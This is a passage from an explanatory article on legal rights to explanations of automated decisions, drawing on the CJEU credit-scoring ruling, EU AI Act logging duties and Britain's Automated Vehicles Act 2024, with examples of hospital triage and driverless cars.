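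Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost. The City of Vienna nevertheless refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had told CK enough. The company had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. Strangely, it had also sent her a score that showed very good credit. CK sued again, and a court in Vienna asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

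An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that CK receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The CJEU instead held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a form she could easily understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement.

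The court reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR right to contest certain automated decisions unless they understand the reasons for them. Even a complete and accurate formula might not show CK what was wrong. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. She might learn, for instance, that she would have passed with the same record at a different address, and could then object to the use of her address. The company also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable score it had sent her.

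Some of this reasoning also applies to safety-critical systems. The court didn't accept complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision, so a hospital should not be able to refuse an explanation merely because it uses a neural network. The words "actually applied" also in effect require the explanation to be faithful, and a plausible story from a language model might not be. A faithful explanation should include principles like the liver score's five-year limit.

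The ruling concerns the person affected, who may have weeks to read an explanation, and doesn't address what a pilot needs in an emergency. Formulas may still be useful to certifiers or investigators, who have the training to check them. The right also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, though an earlier CJEU ruling interpreted this broadly. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to give someone a contract. A hospital that nearly always followed an AI's score might face a similar argument, but a clinician who genuinely reconsidered each case would probably fall outside the rule.

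### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies give several reasons for withholding information, and each calls for a different response. One is to protect trade secrets, meaning information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Publishing Dun & Bradstreet's formula might let competitors copy it. That risk is a reason to limit who sees the formula, but not to deny CK an explanation.

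Other people's privacy can limit what a person is told. The Vienna court's expert thought that, to check her own score, CK should see a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. Such a list could expose other customers' finances. Similarly, a patient who suspects a triage tool of bias would need to know how it ranked hundreds of other patients. A regulator could examine their records and publish results by age and sex without identifying anyone, and she would learn more from those results than from the individual files.

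Security is a reason to withhold information that an attacker could use. If a sticker with a particular pattern makes a driverless car misread a stop sign, publishing the pattern before the company fixes the fault could get someone killed. The company should tell the regulator immediately, and it can publish more once it has updated its cars. In the meantime, passengers and drivers need a warning if they can do something about the danger, but the warning doesn't have to include the pattern.

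Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or violate other people's privacy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The balance depends on the case, but the person should not end up with nothing. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In CK's case, a judge could read the whole formula, check that the company's explanation matched it, and order the company to correct the explanation without giving CK the formula.

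The same arrangement suits safety-critical systems, since a regulator can hold a company to account without publishing its source code. But it works only if the regulator can understand the material and is willing to act on it. The Future of Privacy Forum found that several EU countries had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems. Secrecy can also protect the regulator, as when the agency that runs Medicare kept its AI vendors' failures from the public.

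Publishing the outcome reduces that risk. The European Union's amendment requires the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises some AI systems directly, to publish its enforcement decisions. It must name the companies and give the main findings and any penalties, while taking account of confidential information. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents through the authorities that supervise AI products, so more than one public body can examine the evidence.

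### The hospital may not have the records

An organisation with a clear duty to explain a decision may still be unable to do so. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article by Piernot and the lawyer Ana Jankov, points out that an AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, software and people under the control of different organisations. The company using the system often records the inputs and outputs, but not the version of the model, the instructions it received, the documents it looked up, or the thresholds that turned its output into a decision.

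Suppose the triage tool combines a language model from one company with software from another. The woman with chest pain complains in autumn about a decision made in spring. The hospital has her symptoms and the tool's answer, "low priority". Since then, the software company has changed the threshold for high priority and the model's developer has replaced the model. If the hospital ran her case again, the tool might answer "high priority", and the hospital couldn't tell her which change caused the difference, or whether the original answer followed from the settings in use at the time.

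The AI Act closes only part of this gap. Article 13 requires instructions on collecting and interpreting the system's logs "where relevant". Deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. A patient might complain after that period, and the most useful records may be on a supplier's servers.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The hospital isn't a party to this agreement, so it should get its own contractual right to the records before it buys the tool. At a minimum, each decision needs a record of the model version, the inputs, the settings, and what the nurse saw and did. These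 records would contain sensitive health data, so the hospital would also need to restrict access and decide when to delete them.

### Britain's approach to driverless cars

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on incidents rather than an individual's right to an explanation. It allows the government to require companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to collect and share safety information. It also provides for specialist inspectors who can investigate incidents and obtain evidence from the companies. Like aviation safety investigators, they look for ways to prevent further harm and don't decide who was to blame.

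The Act makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or to withhold safety information in certain circumstances. A more serious offence applies if someone then dies or is badly hurt. These offences target conduct like Cruise's after the San Francisco crash. Each company must also name a senior person who is responsible for the information it provides and can be held personally liable.

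The Act helps an injured pedestrian less directly, because it gives her no right to an explanation like the one in Article 86. She benefits if inspectors find the fault and the company corrects it, but she may need a court's help to get evidence for a compensation claim. Much also depends on detailed regulations, which will need to specify what each vehicle records and how long the data must be kept so that inspectors can obtain it. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.
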